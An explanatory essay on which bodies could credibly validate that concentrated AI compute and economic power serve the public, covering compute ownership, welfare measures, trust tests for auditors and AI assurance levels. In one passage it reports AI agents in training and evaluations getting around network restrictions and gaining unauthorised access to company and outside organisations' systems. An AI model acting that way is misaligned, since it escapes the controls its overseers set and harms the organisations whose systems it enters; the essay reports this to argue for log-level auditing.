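# Which institutions could be trusted to validate that concentrated economic or computing power serves the public

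## What does it mean to validate that concentrated power serves the public?

Validating that concentrated power serves the public means checking a power holder's claims about public benefit against evidence. A power holder is a company, investment fund, state or individual that controls a very large amount of money or computing power. A validator is a body that checks these claims and publicly states whether they hold. Auditors have long done this for company accounts. The same need has arisen in artificial intelligence (AI), where a few firms own most of the computing hardware and some developers say their purpose is to benefit everyone. For example, the stated mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity.

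### How much power, and of what kind

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tallies spending plans by company and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, including about $220 billion by Amazon and $170 billion by Microsoft. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The plans have grown since January, when the same four companies' guidance came to about $640 billion. *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times), relaying The New York Times, reports that the money is going to data centres and other capital projects, and that most of it is for AI.

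The other figure is for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that five companies (the same four plus Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures each chip's computing power relative to one Nvidia H100. Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch relies on vendors' earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Its estimates of Chinese compute leave out smuggled chips.

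Owning compute is different from using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip towards the cloud company that rents it out, not the laboratory that runs its models on it. A companion dataset, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), counts chips by user instead. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about 1.2 million. Both companies own very little of this hardware. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading laboratories together probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, though their share could grow a great deal within a few years.

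So "power is concentrated" can mean at least four things, and a body that looks at one can easily miss the others.

Market power is the ability to set terms for customers and rivals. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, wrote *The empty national AI policy framework* for Brookings in 2026. It describes a market in which a few firms own the cloud services, the models and the software that links models to applications. Anyone who builds on AI must accept those firms' terms.

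*Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) distinguishes the monopoly power of companies from a few individuals' control over those companies. It reports that Mark Zuckerberg has over 60% of the votes at Meta, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Control of compute is the power to decide what the chips do. The laboratory holds part of that power because it chooses what to run, and the cloud company holds part because it chooses whom to rent to. Shareholder records and market-share tables don't show how the power is divided between them.

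Political influence is the ability to shape the rules that govern all of this. Renta's example is Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In 2025 the state rewrote its corporate law after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies elsewhere, and the new law makes it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny of deals in which they have a personal interest. Renta writes for an advocacy group, Americans for Financial Reform, and she interprets the motives as a critic. But the episode illustrates why influence belongs on the list, because a power holder with enough influence over the rules can change what a validator has the right to see.

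### Three claims in one sentence

The statement "We use this power for the public good" contains three claims that require different evidence. Suppose a company announces that it will set aside a tenth of its compute for medical research, for the benefit of all.

The announcement includes a use claim, that the company uses its power as it says it does. An outsider could settle this with allocation logs, contracts and electricity records if the company shared them. The work is tedious and fairly close to ordinary auditing.

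The benefit claim goes further and holds that the gains are a broad public benefit, reaching most of the people affected and not only the company's owners, customers and allies. The company's logs are nearly useless for checking this. The relevant evidence is in clinics and pharmacies, and it concerns who receives the new treatments, at what price, and what those patients would have had otherwise. Measuring such a benefit is a separate and hard problem.

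The correction claim is that the public can change or withdraw the power if things go badly. Suppose the medical programme works and reaches everyone, but the company ends it next spring because its chips earn more elsewhere. The claim holds only if somebody outside the company could have prevented that. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the most usable account of what such control requires. There must be identifiable people who can notice that something has gone badly wrong, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo the decision, and who stand to lose something if they fail to act. The paper asks for a named decision owner, a date on which the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. It calls a stop that nobody has ever tried "a claim, not a fact".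 The natural evidence for a correction claim is therefore something like a fire drill. The paper also warns against counting stops as a score, since the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is better evidence of control.

Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, explains why good results cannot replace the public's ability to correct those in power. On the republican view, a person is unfree when somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if that somebody is kind. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to technology companies, which can affect what people do and think without facing any matching power in return, and concludes that people should obtain a degree of "counter-control" over them. Even for a reader who doesn't accept the whole philosophy, the claim that a company benefits the public is separate from the claim that the public can correct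 it. A public might have every legal power to correct a company and still get very little from it.

Some of what power holders say concerns the past, but much of it is promises about the future. Under ISO (2019), the international standard for bodies that check claims, verification confirms that a claim is truthfully stated, while validation confirms only that a claim is plausible for its intended future use. ISS's *verification*, a glossary entry from the Serbian standards institute, ties verification to objective evidence about events that have already occurred. A validator in the broad sense does both jobs. The company's medical programme could be verified after a year of operation, but on the day of the announcement a validator could honestly find, at most, that its claims are plausible. The ISO standard also allows "first-party" checks, in which an organisation checks its own claims,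 so a document can be labelled "validated" without any outsider having been involved.

### Checking, commanding, owning and advising

A validator makes findings, while a regulator makes rules and can punish those who break them. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' account, companies build and decide, independent evaluators can examine and warn, and governments can regulate, but only within their own borders. One body can hold two of these roles, as a bank supervisor does when it both inspects banks and gives them orders. The roles are still worth considering separately, because a regulator that cannot inspect issues orders without knowing the facts, and an inspector with no regulator behind it relies on others to act on its findings. The expert federal agency that Wheeler and Baer propose would be a regulator, since it would set enforceable obligations. It would need validators, on its staff or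 outside it, to know whether companies were meeting those obligations.

Ownership brings votes, a share of the profits and sometimes information. But an owner gains when outsiders believe the company's claims, which makes it awkward for the owner to test them. This applies to a state or a public fund that holds shares as much as to a private investor. An adviser tells the power holder what it ought to do, usually in private, and if she later checks the result, she is assessing her own advice.

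Checking that an AI company is safe also differs from checking that it benefits the public. The two are easy to confuse because nearly all current work on outside scrutiny of AI companies concerns safety. The fullest proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of the most advanced developers' claims about safety and security, based on deep access to non-public information. The audits would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour by the systems, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or the encouragement of self-harm. None of these categories covers who gets the gains, so a company could pass an audit at the highest level, at which auditors can rule out significant deception, and still keep nearly all the benefit for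 its shareholders.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes among the dangers of concentrated power cases where the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend. A test of whether a model obeys its operator would find no problem in any of them. Safety auditing could still help with part of validating that power serves the public. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and how compute is allocated, which is the evidence needed to check claims about how power is used. Checking claims that the public benefits would require a different kind of investigator.

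### Why the public needs someone to look, and who checks the looker

Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may have different goals. For example, a homeowner who cannot see inside a finished wall can trust the builder, break open the plaster, or pay a surveyor who knows where to look.

The public is in a position like the homeowner's, but with further disadvantages. It never hired the companies that own most AI compute; at most it elected governments that let them operate. It also can't simply inspect these companies itself, because many of the relevant details are, as Brundage and colleagues accept, confidential for good reasons and need an expert to interpret them. When a developer does let an outsider in, it is usually under a private contract that gives the developer considerable say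 over the timing, the scope and what the outsider publishes.

Two cases that Rosenbacke and colleagues recount suggest that a company may not know what its own AI systems have done, whereas the textbook version assumes that the agent knows its own actions. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A validator would have needed to see the logs, because testing only whether managers were telling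 the truth as they knew it could have missed all of this.

Hiring an auditor doesn't fully solve the problem, because the auditor also has her own knowledge and interests, and someone has to check her work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. But someone would still have to oversee this new body and the government behind it.

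In practice, the bodies that check power also have to check one another. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) lists several that can call somebody to account: citizens hold policymakers to account through elections, regulators hold companies to account, and groups of affected people can start audits and publish the results. None of these needs to be beyond suspicion if each answers to another that it does not control. But a large enough power holder may influence several of them at once. Its systems can affect what voters read, its money can reach lawmakers, and a watchdog can over time come to serve those it watches, which is known as capture. Critics can also have financial ties to the companies they discuss. Wheeler and Baer ask who is in charge of those in charge in an essay published by Brookings, which discloses below the text that Google, Amazon and Meta are among its donors and says that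 donations did not influence the findings. That may well be true, but readers can check it only by judging the argument on its merits, which publication at least makes possible.

### Break it up, or supervise it?

Some authors think validation is hopeless at the present scale of concentration. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democratic oversight of the economy has already failed to reverse the inequality that private power produces. Because AI is joined to that same power, the paper calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to keep it in check. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the fight over AI as one about power, not progress. It says the industry keeps its power partly by controlling information, gatekeeping infrastructure and supporting political allies. Each of these would also prevent a validator from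 doing its job. If a company controls the evidence and the tools for examining it, and has the goodwill of the officials who would act on it, there is little reason to trust a favourable finding, and the remedy has to be a smaller company. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) offers a precedent from the New Deal era, when antitrust was understood as a way to discipline concentrated private power as well as to make markets efficient.

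Supporters of supervision often agree that concentration is dangerous. Wheeler and Baer call the concentration of AI decisions in a few hands the more immediate danger, but they still want an agency, fair access and competition under public rules. One reason is that large firms can do things that small firms presumably could not. OpenAI uses the fleet that Epoch describes both to serve around a billion users and to do research. Another reason is that dispersal has its own risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises the question of whether anyone could monitor powerful capabilities once they are widely spread, and concludes of concentration and diffusion that "neither pattern is automatically safe". Companies are also racing each other, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each can slow its own pace but not the others'. Splitting five companies into fifteen would not obviously help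 with that, and might make it worse.

Neither camp has proved its case. Critics fairly complain that oversight has not reversed inequality, but most oversight never had that aim, and a well-placed inspector might still catch a false statement about what a data centre is doing. Claims about the benefits of scale also need checking, since a billion users are evidence that people want a product but little evidence of where the gains end up. The camps disagree mainly about whether a validator can stay independent of an organisation many times its size. Their two remedies can be combined, and *The Digital Gorilla* puts competing developers, oversight bodies with subpoena power and publicly owned AI infrastructure into one scheme. A competition authority that wanted to split a cloud company would first have to establish who controls which chips and on what terms, and for now public knowledge of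 this rests largely on estimates such as Epoch's.

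## How could anyone measure whether the public is broadly served?

Critics and supporters of large AI companies disagree about who gains from them, and settling the matter requires first deciding what counts as a gain. Suppose a company gives every pupil in a country a free AI tutor. Test scores rise, most of all among the poorest children. But the company never asked parents or teachers whether they wanted the tutor, and it can alter or withdraw it at any time. The company can be judged by at least three standards, and the conclusion depends on which one is used.

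### Welfare, freedom and having a say

On a welfare view, serving the public means making people's lives go better, with attention to who benefits. The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, made up of economists and statisticians, takes this view in *Counting What Counts* (2026), which defines progress as well-being that is equitable, inclusive and sustainable. The tutoring company does well by that definition, though a validator would also have to ask how long the tutor will last.

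Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop modern republicanism, would look at what the company could do as well as what it does. He holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*). Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) traces this idea of freedom as non-domination to Roman thinkers. He gives an example in the online magazine Persuasion that fits a generous company. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes as it wished, so the colonists were better off but no freer. On this view the tutoring company fails Pettit's test, because the pupils depend on its goodwill.

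Power can be discretionary without being arbitrary. Congress leaves the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, much discretion, but the bank must answer for how it pursues publicly known goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of what keeps power from being arbitrary. On the procedural account, effective and commonly known rules must reliably constrain it. On the democratic account, the people affected must control it, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's illustration, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he holds that power on her terms. A company's stated public purpose, even when it is a legal duty of the directors of a public benefit corporation, would control the company's power in a similar way only if somebody could hold the company to it.

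Fair procedure is a separate standard. It requires that the public had a say in the decision, whatever the result. James Bohman, Cécile Laborde and Rainer Forst hold versions of the democratic account, which comes close to this standard, but having a say once is less than having control. Suppose parents approve the tutor in a well-run referendum, under a contract that lets the company change the tutor at will for twenty years. The procedure was fair, but the pupils still depend on the company's goodwill. Now suppose a government imposes a strict charter on the company without consulting anyone, and courts enforce it. The company can no longer do as it pleases, which satisfies the procedural account of non-domination, but the public had no say. A validator who looked only at test scores might find no difference between the two cases.

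Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that non-domination is only another name for being secure against interference, an objection that perhaps goes back to William Paley in 1785. If they are right, a validator could estimate from a company's record how likely it is to misuse its position, and a long good record would be strong evidence that misuse is unlikely. Pettit replies that someone with an exceptionally kind master is fairly secure but still has a master. If he is right, the validator should ignore the record and find out who could stop the company. Niko Kolodny has more recently challenged republicans' use of non-domination to decide what the law and the state should do.

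Public benefit probably includes more than non-domination. If properly made rules regulated every detail of life in a community, nobody would be subject to arbitrary power, but few people would want to live there. A validator would probably be safest reporting on welfare, control and procedure separately.

### GDP, and the value of things that cost nothing

Of the three, welfare has the most developed measures. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Its designers meant it to track the scale of economic activity, but it slowly became a proxy for how well a society is doing. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone, since much faster productivity growth could come with mass unemployment and new weapons. The group instead proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators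 in areas such as health, education, security, social cohesion and inequality. But these indicators describe whole countries, so they can't show how much of a rise in healthy life expectancy, for example, a particular company caused.

GDP also misses most of what people get from a free chatbot. Economists try to capture this with consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what she pays for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated it for AI chatbots in the United States in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They surveyed about 1,500 users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, and asked each whether she would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They fitted a demand curve to the answers and took the area under it, up to $500, as the mean valuation, which was $124.50 a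 month in March 2026. Multiplying that by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of about $172 billion a year.

The median was only about $11. The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another, so it has risen fast on either figure. Much of the gap between the mean and the median comes from a small group of enthusiasts. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and counting each of them at exactly $500 contributes $60 to the mean, or about half of it. The typical gain across the whole population is smaller still, because on the paper's adoption figures 44% of adults under 65 don't use these tools. The median adult under 65 therefore gains only about as much as a user around the 10th percentile of gains among users.

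The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?* puts the updated total at $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think consumers are getting most of the gains. They compare the surplus with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2025, a figure that comes from a forecast by the research firm Gartner and excludes sales to businesses. They also cite the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that the innovators behind the major technologies of roughly 1950 to 2000 kept only about 3% of what society gained from them. A company could fairly cite both findings in its defence, but Nordhaus's figure doesn't show how the other 97% was divided among everyone else. It is also an average over half a century of inventions, so it is weak evidence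 about one company with few rivals.

### Prices, wages and chips

Prices and access are easier to observe. The share of American adults using generative AI rose from 48% in early 2025 to 56% late that year, and most users pay little or nothing. But access is a poor guide to benefit. In the chatbot survey, regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users', while a paid subscription added only $2.90. A price of zero today is also no evidence of what the company will charge once people depend on the product.

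Consumer surplus and prices both measure how people fare as customers, but most adults also need to earn a living. A translator might value a chatbot at $50 a month and have lost half her income to it, and the survey would record only the $50. About 20% of its respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would automate their job. Wage data could fill part of this gap if somebody broke them down by occupation and age, because averages can hide such losses. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recalls that the Industrial Revolution eventually raised average incomes, but that many people's living standards stagnated for decades along the way.

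Ownership records would show who gains from profits and rising share prices, which the chatbot survey leaves out. They would show less about who has control, because a saver whose pension fund holds shares in an AI company may make some money from the company but have almost no influence over it.

The share of compute open to researchers and public bodies would be a more direct measure of whether the public can use this power for its own purposes. A validator would need a separate count of the hours that universities, hospitals and public agencies can get, on which chips and at what price. Figures on chip ownership don't show this, because one owner's chips can serve many users. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, its other internal needs and outside cloud customers, which could include a university. Epoch AI's estimates of use don't show it either, since they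 cover only five leading developers. Even the separate count would measure only access, and the benefit would depend on what these institutions did with it.

### Figures from the companies themselves

Some of the most detailed data on how people use AI come from the companies that sell it. The January edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) measured how complex users' tasks were, how much autonomy they gave Claude and how successful it was. Anthropic did this by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts, so a Claude model was grading Claude's work. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) added first results from a survey on how people think AI is changing their jobs. OpenAI's equivalent, Signals, reports ChatGPT use by region, age group and type of task, and OpenAI presents it as a complement to official statistics. A mid-2026 release tracks users' ages in 111 countries, and anyone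 can download the data.

The figures may well be accurate. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked users what they did with these tools, the answers broadly matched earlier research on confidential ChatGPT conversations. But the company decides what to count, and outsiders who see only the summary tables can't check them against the conversations. The figures also mainly measure use, and the number of messages can rise because a tool helps people or because they have to repeat a question.

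### One gain, ten people

The choice of statistic can greatly change how widely a gain appears to be shared. If a company's technology brings ten people a total gain of 100, with 91 going to one person and 1 to each of the others, the mean gain is 10 and the median is 1. The company can truthfully say that everyone gained and that the average gain was 10, although nobody got close to 10. A critic can also truthfully say that one person got 91% of the total. The chatbot survey's results are similarly skewed, with a mean about eleven times the median.

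All these statements assume that the ten people would have gained nothing without the company. Economists call what would have happened otherwise the counterfactual. The table below keeps the outcome fixed, at 91 for one person and 1 for each of the other nine, and changes only the counterfactual.

| Gains without the company | Its effect on the one | Its effect on each of the nine | Total effect | Mean | Median |
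|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for anyone | +91 | +1 | +100 | +10 | +1 |
| 3 for everyone | +88 | −2 | +70 | +7 | −2 |
| 90 for the one, nothing for the nine | +1 | +1 | +10 | +1 | +1 |

In the middle row, the company pushed out a smaller rival whose product would have given everyone a gain of 3. The total gain is still larger with the company, but nine out of ten people are worse off. In the bottom row, the lucky person would have made 90 anyway, perhaps from rising land values. The company then deserves credit for only a tenth of the apparent gain, but it spread that tenth evenly. An auditor with perfect records of who received what could not tell which row was true.

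The chatbot survey's counterfactual is a month without any AI tools. A person who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini, and the survey found no significant difference in valuation between users of different products. One company's contribution to the $172 billion may therefore be much smaller than its share of users suggests. Respondents also imagine losing the tools while everyone else keeps them. Some may want a large payment mainly because they would fall behind their colleagues, and that part of the valuation would disappear if nobody had the tools.

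Random assignment can sometimes provide better evidence. If the tutoring company started in randomly chosen schools, the remaining schools would show roughly what pupils would have learned without it. Nobody can run such a comparison for the concentration of power as a whole, because there is no second economy where fifteen small companies own the chips to compare with ours.

### When a measure becomes a target

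Even a good measure tends to get worse once a company is rewarded for meeting it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A statistic tracks public benefit because of how people behave when nothing depends on it. Once money is at stake, the company looks for the cheapest way to raise the number, which may do little for the public.

Suppose a government offered a company cheap electricity for as long as the average value its users placed on AI tools kept rising. The company could raise that value by improving its product, but also by making the product habit-forming or by buying competing products and shutting them down, since people demand more money to give up something they can't replace. Either of the last two tactics would raise measured surplus while leaving users worse off. A promise to reserve a tenth of all chip-hours for universities has a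 similar weakness, because the company could meet it with its oldest chips in the middle of the night.

Using many measures makes manipulation harder, because a company would have to distort all of them, but it also lets the company quote whichever ones went up. People consulted by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default, and the United Nations (2026) reports continuing disagreement over whether to have a single index, a few headline numbers or none. Measures can also change as problems appear. Britain, which tracks 59 indicators of well-being, put more weight on inequality after the COVID-19 pandemic exposed gaps in pay and unpaid care.

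### Who picks the standard

An auditor would pass the company in the table's middle row if she judged it by its mean effect, but fail it if she used the median. Her training doesn't equip her to decide whether a gain of 88 for one person makes up for a loss of 2 for each of nine others. She also has no special authority to decide whether "the public" means the company's users, the citizens of its home country, or people abroad whom it affects. These are political choices, and an auditor who makes them without disclosing them is deciding the verdict before she has looked at the evidence.

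The UN's work on GDP offers one model for dividing responsibility between governments and statisticians. The UN describes this work as moving from an expert-led technical phase to a political phase in which member states seek agreement. Under the emerging approach, governments keep control of the political direction and national statistical offices do the technical work. Governments, civil society groups and others made more than 160 submissions on what the new framework should contain.

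The model has weaknesses when applied to concentrated power. Many participants in the expert group's consultations cautioned against politically sensitive or contested indicators, and measures of who controls whom are likely to be both. The group also accepts that some wrongs, such as torture and forced disappearances, can't be meaningfully quantified. Governments hold a good deal of concentrated power too, so they would be writing a standard that others could use to judge them, which is a reason to involve legislatures and the wider public, perhaps through panels of citizens. Until someone with the authority to choose a standard does so, an auditor can publish the result under each standard and each plausible counterfactual, and say which of them the company used in its own announcement.

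## What makes a validating body trustworthy?

Few readers can check an auditor's figures, so even when she reports her results under every plausible standard, they have to decide whether to believe her. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, separates trust, an attitude people hold, from trustworthiness, a quality of the person or institution they rely on. Both trust and mistrust can be misplaced. Investors trusted the American fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions of dollars and lost them, while some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. O'Neill's aim, in the words of her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

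Polls are little help in judging whether a validating body is trustworthy. In 2007, 90% of British respondents told Ipsos MORI that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists, but neither figure shows whether a particular doctor or journalist is honest. Similarly, Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) cites a survey in which about three in four Californians wanted the government to require tests of advanced models. The survey is good evidence that Californians want testing, but it doesn't show how good the testers are.

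Trustworthiness is hard to observe because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. O'Neill therefore recommends judging particular claims and commitments, and looking for evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motive. Most people can't do this for a data centre, so they need somebody to gather the evidence for them. On her account, an audit should give the audited body a reason to behave well and give non-experts something they can use to decide whether to trust it. A procedure can look thorough and still not help non-experts decide. Her example is the medical consent form, which protects the hospital from liability even though many patients who sign it can't understand it.

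O'Neill also finds it striking that reported trust fell during the decades when audit expanded. This is weaker evidence against audit than it looks, because by her own argument polls record attitudes rather than how people act. In her Reith Lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), she had doubted that people really trusted less, since they still drank tap water and asked for operations.

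### Seven tests

Seven tests for a validator follow from this account, though O'Neill does not list them. The company that promised a tenth of its compute to medical research is again the example.

People trust particular claims, so the validator needs a standard that the power holder cannot change at will. If the company can redefine "medical research" next year to include advertising for a fitness app, the validator will end up confirming a promise that nobody else would recognise. New wording is a warning sign if it appears shortly before a check is due and no outsider has agreed to it.

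The validator also needs access to any evidence that would disprove the claim if it were false. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that reach the wrong conclusion about a company despite correctly assessing what they examined, for instance because the auditor saw only its best-behaved system. Flawless logs from one data centre could similarly mislead an auditor about the company's whole fleet. If a report relies on the company's written statements for the most important points, the auditor probably had too little access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as established auditing standards provide, which makes refusal less attractive.

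Access helps only if the auditor can interpret what she sees. That competence is hard to maintain. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor who uses only the company's own metrics and can't say what result would have counted against the company has probably fallen behind.

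A validating body's independence affects its honesty and motives. Independence depends on how its members are appointed, how they are funded and how secure their positions are, and a weakness in one can cancel strength in the others. An auditor with a guaranteed budget may still hesitate to criticize a company if her report is due in February and the company decides in March whether to reappoint her.

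Freedom to publish gives the public the evidence that O'Neill asks for. The validator must be free to publish unfavourable findings and a plain account of what it could not examine. If the company approves the text, or passages are missing without a stated reason, readers can't know what they are relying on. A 900-page report that only engineers can follow also fails most of the public, even if it leaves nothing out.

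A company whose claim fails an audit needs to face a consequence, such as losing a subsidy or a contract. Otherwise, the audit gives it no reason to behave better. The same adverse finding year after year is a sign that the consequence is missing or too weak.

Lastly, outsiders need a way to contest the verdict. O'Neill recalls that Socrates distrusted written words because readers could not question them, and she thinks people place trust well when they can check a claim with its source. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft and put its objections on record. A hospital that never received the compute it was promised needs a similar opportunity, because errors in the power holder's favour will tend to stay if only the power holder can reopen a finding.

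A validator's strengths on some of these tests do not make up for failing another. Suppose a body has a fixed standard, excellent engineers, secure funding, full freedom to publish, automatic penalties and an open appeals process, but the company chooses which logs it sees. Its verdict may then be worse than no verdict, because its other strengths lend credibility to evidence the company selected. If the same body had full access but no right to publish, it would know the truth but could not tell the public. If its findings carried no automatic penalties, the damage would be slower, since legislators or customers might eventually act on what it published. But if nobody ever did, the company could treat the audit as a modest running cost. Without a way to challenge verdicts, a correct one is still useful, but outsiders cannot get a wrong one changed.

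### What other lists add

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to rule on its content decisions. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they name three components of effective oversight: independent and representative overseers, standards outside the company's day-to-day control, and transparency about decisions and the company's responses to them. Their more specific minimum conditions include irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal of members only for cause, published reasons, a duty to act, and a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both.

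These conditions closely match the tests of standard, independence, publication and consequence, but they include no right to inspect internal records and no way for outsiders to appeal against the overseers. A body that rules on posts can probably manage without much inspection, since it can usually read the post, but one that rules on the use of a million chips needs to inspect records. Yoshino and Lemos, who are Board members recommending a structure much like their own, also want members from many regions and cultures, which none of the seven tests requires. Representation would matter most for the political choice of who counts as "the public", and much less for reading electricity records.

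The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have full editorial control, no significant other business with the leading AI companies and no reward that depends on the findings. It also calls for each company to admit several evaluating organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. This last condition is useful because lay readers can see from published disagreements between experts where the evidence is thin.

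Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied how communities manage shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. In 1990 she proposed eight principles that characterise lasting institutions for managing such resources. One is that monitors answer to the users of the resource or are users themselves. In the irrigation systems she describes in *Governing the Commons*, farmers take turns with the water, and each watches the others because he wants his full turn. Where a community employs guards, the farmers watch them too, so one lazy guard does not make the system fail.

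Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies that had tested Ostrom's principles and found them well supported. These field studies observe existing institutions, so they can't easily show how much of the success is due to accountable monitors. The conditions also make monitoring easier. A farmer can see the ditch and loses water if somebody cheats, whereas a chatbot user can't see a data centre and may not notice any loss. The idea of redundancy probably carries over, with affected people keeping watch on the professional monitors.

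### From limited testing to treaty-grade assurance

Auditors can pass the access test to different degrees, and their findings deserve different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor saw and what she had to take on trust. They designed the levels for claims about safety and security, but the same logic applies to claims about how a company uses its compute.

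| Level | Duration | Access the auditor needs | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off; an organisation chart and written statements | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the system's internals; samples of training logs; compute allocation records; records of decisions; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
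| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision; compute records secured by cryptography | Collusion between several parties; tampering with hardware or monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the whole infrastructure; model weights and training data; unannounced visits to facilities | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

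At Level 1, the auditor of the medical programme would have to take the company's word for how it allocated compute. At Level 2, she could compare a sample of allocation records with what staff told her, which would probably expose sloppy accounting but not a careful fraud. At Level 3, she could account for all the company's major uses of compute and would notice if a large commercial project were running on chips reserved for hospitals.

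Level 4 is for people who assume that the company, or a state behind it, will cheat whenever it can. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering and offer bounties to whistleblowers who report hidden compute. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" because they have in mind agreements such as one between the United States and China on AI safety. Even Level 4 would not test the claim that the company's power benefits the public.

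The independence requirements also become stricter at higher levels. Level 1 requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between the company and the auditor, and requires the auditor to have other sources of revenue. At Level 3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. Level 4 would probably need government involvement.

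Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even $5 million is only about 0.002% of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, so cost is a poor excuse for a company of that size to avoid an audit. The technical obstacles are more serious, because only Level 1 was achievable in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected Level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. For now, trusting a favourable audit partly means assuming that the company is not trying to deceive anyone.

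### Access by permission

Deep access usually comes from the power holder, who can attach conditions to it. The best-documented example is a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which outside academics conducted with Meta researchers. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor and the project's official observer, watched 350 online meetings and held 41 interviews. He described the arrangement to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

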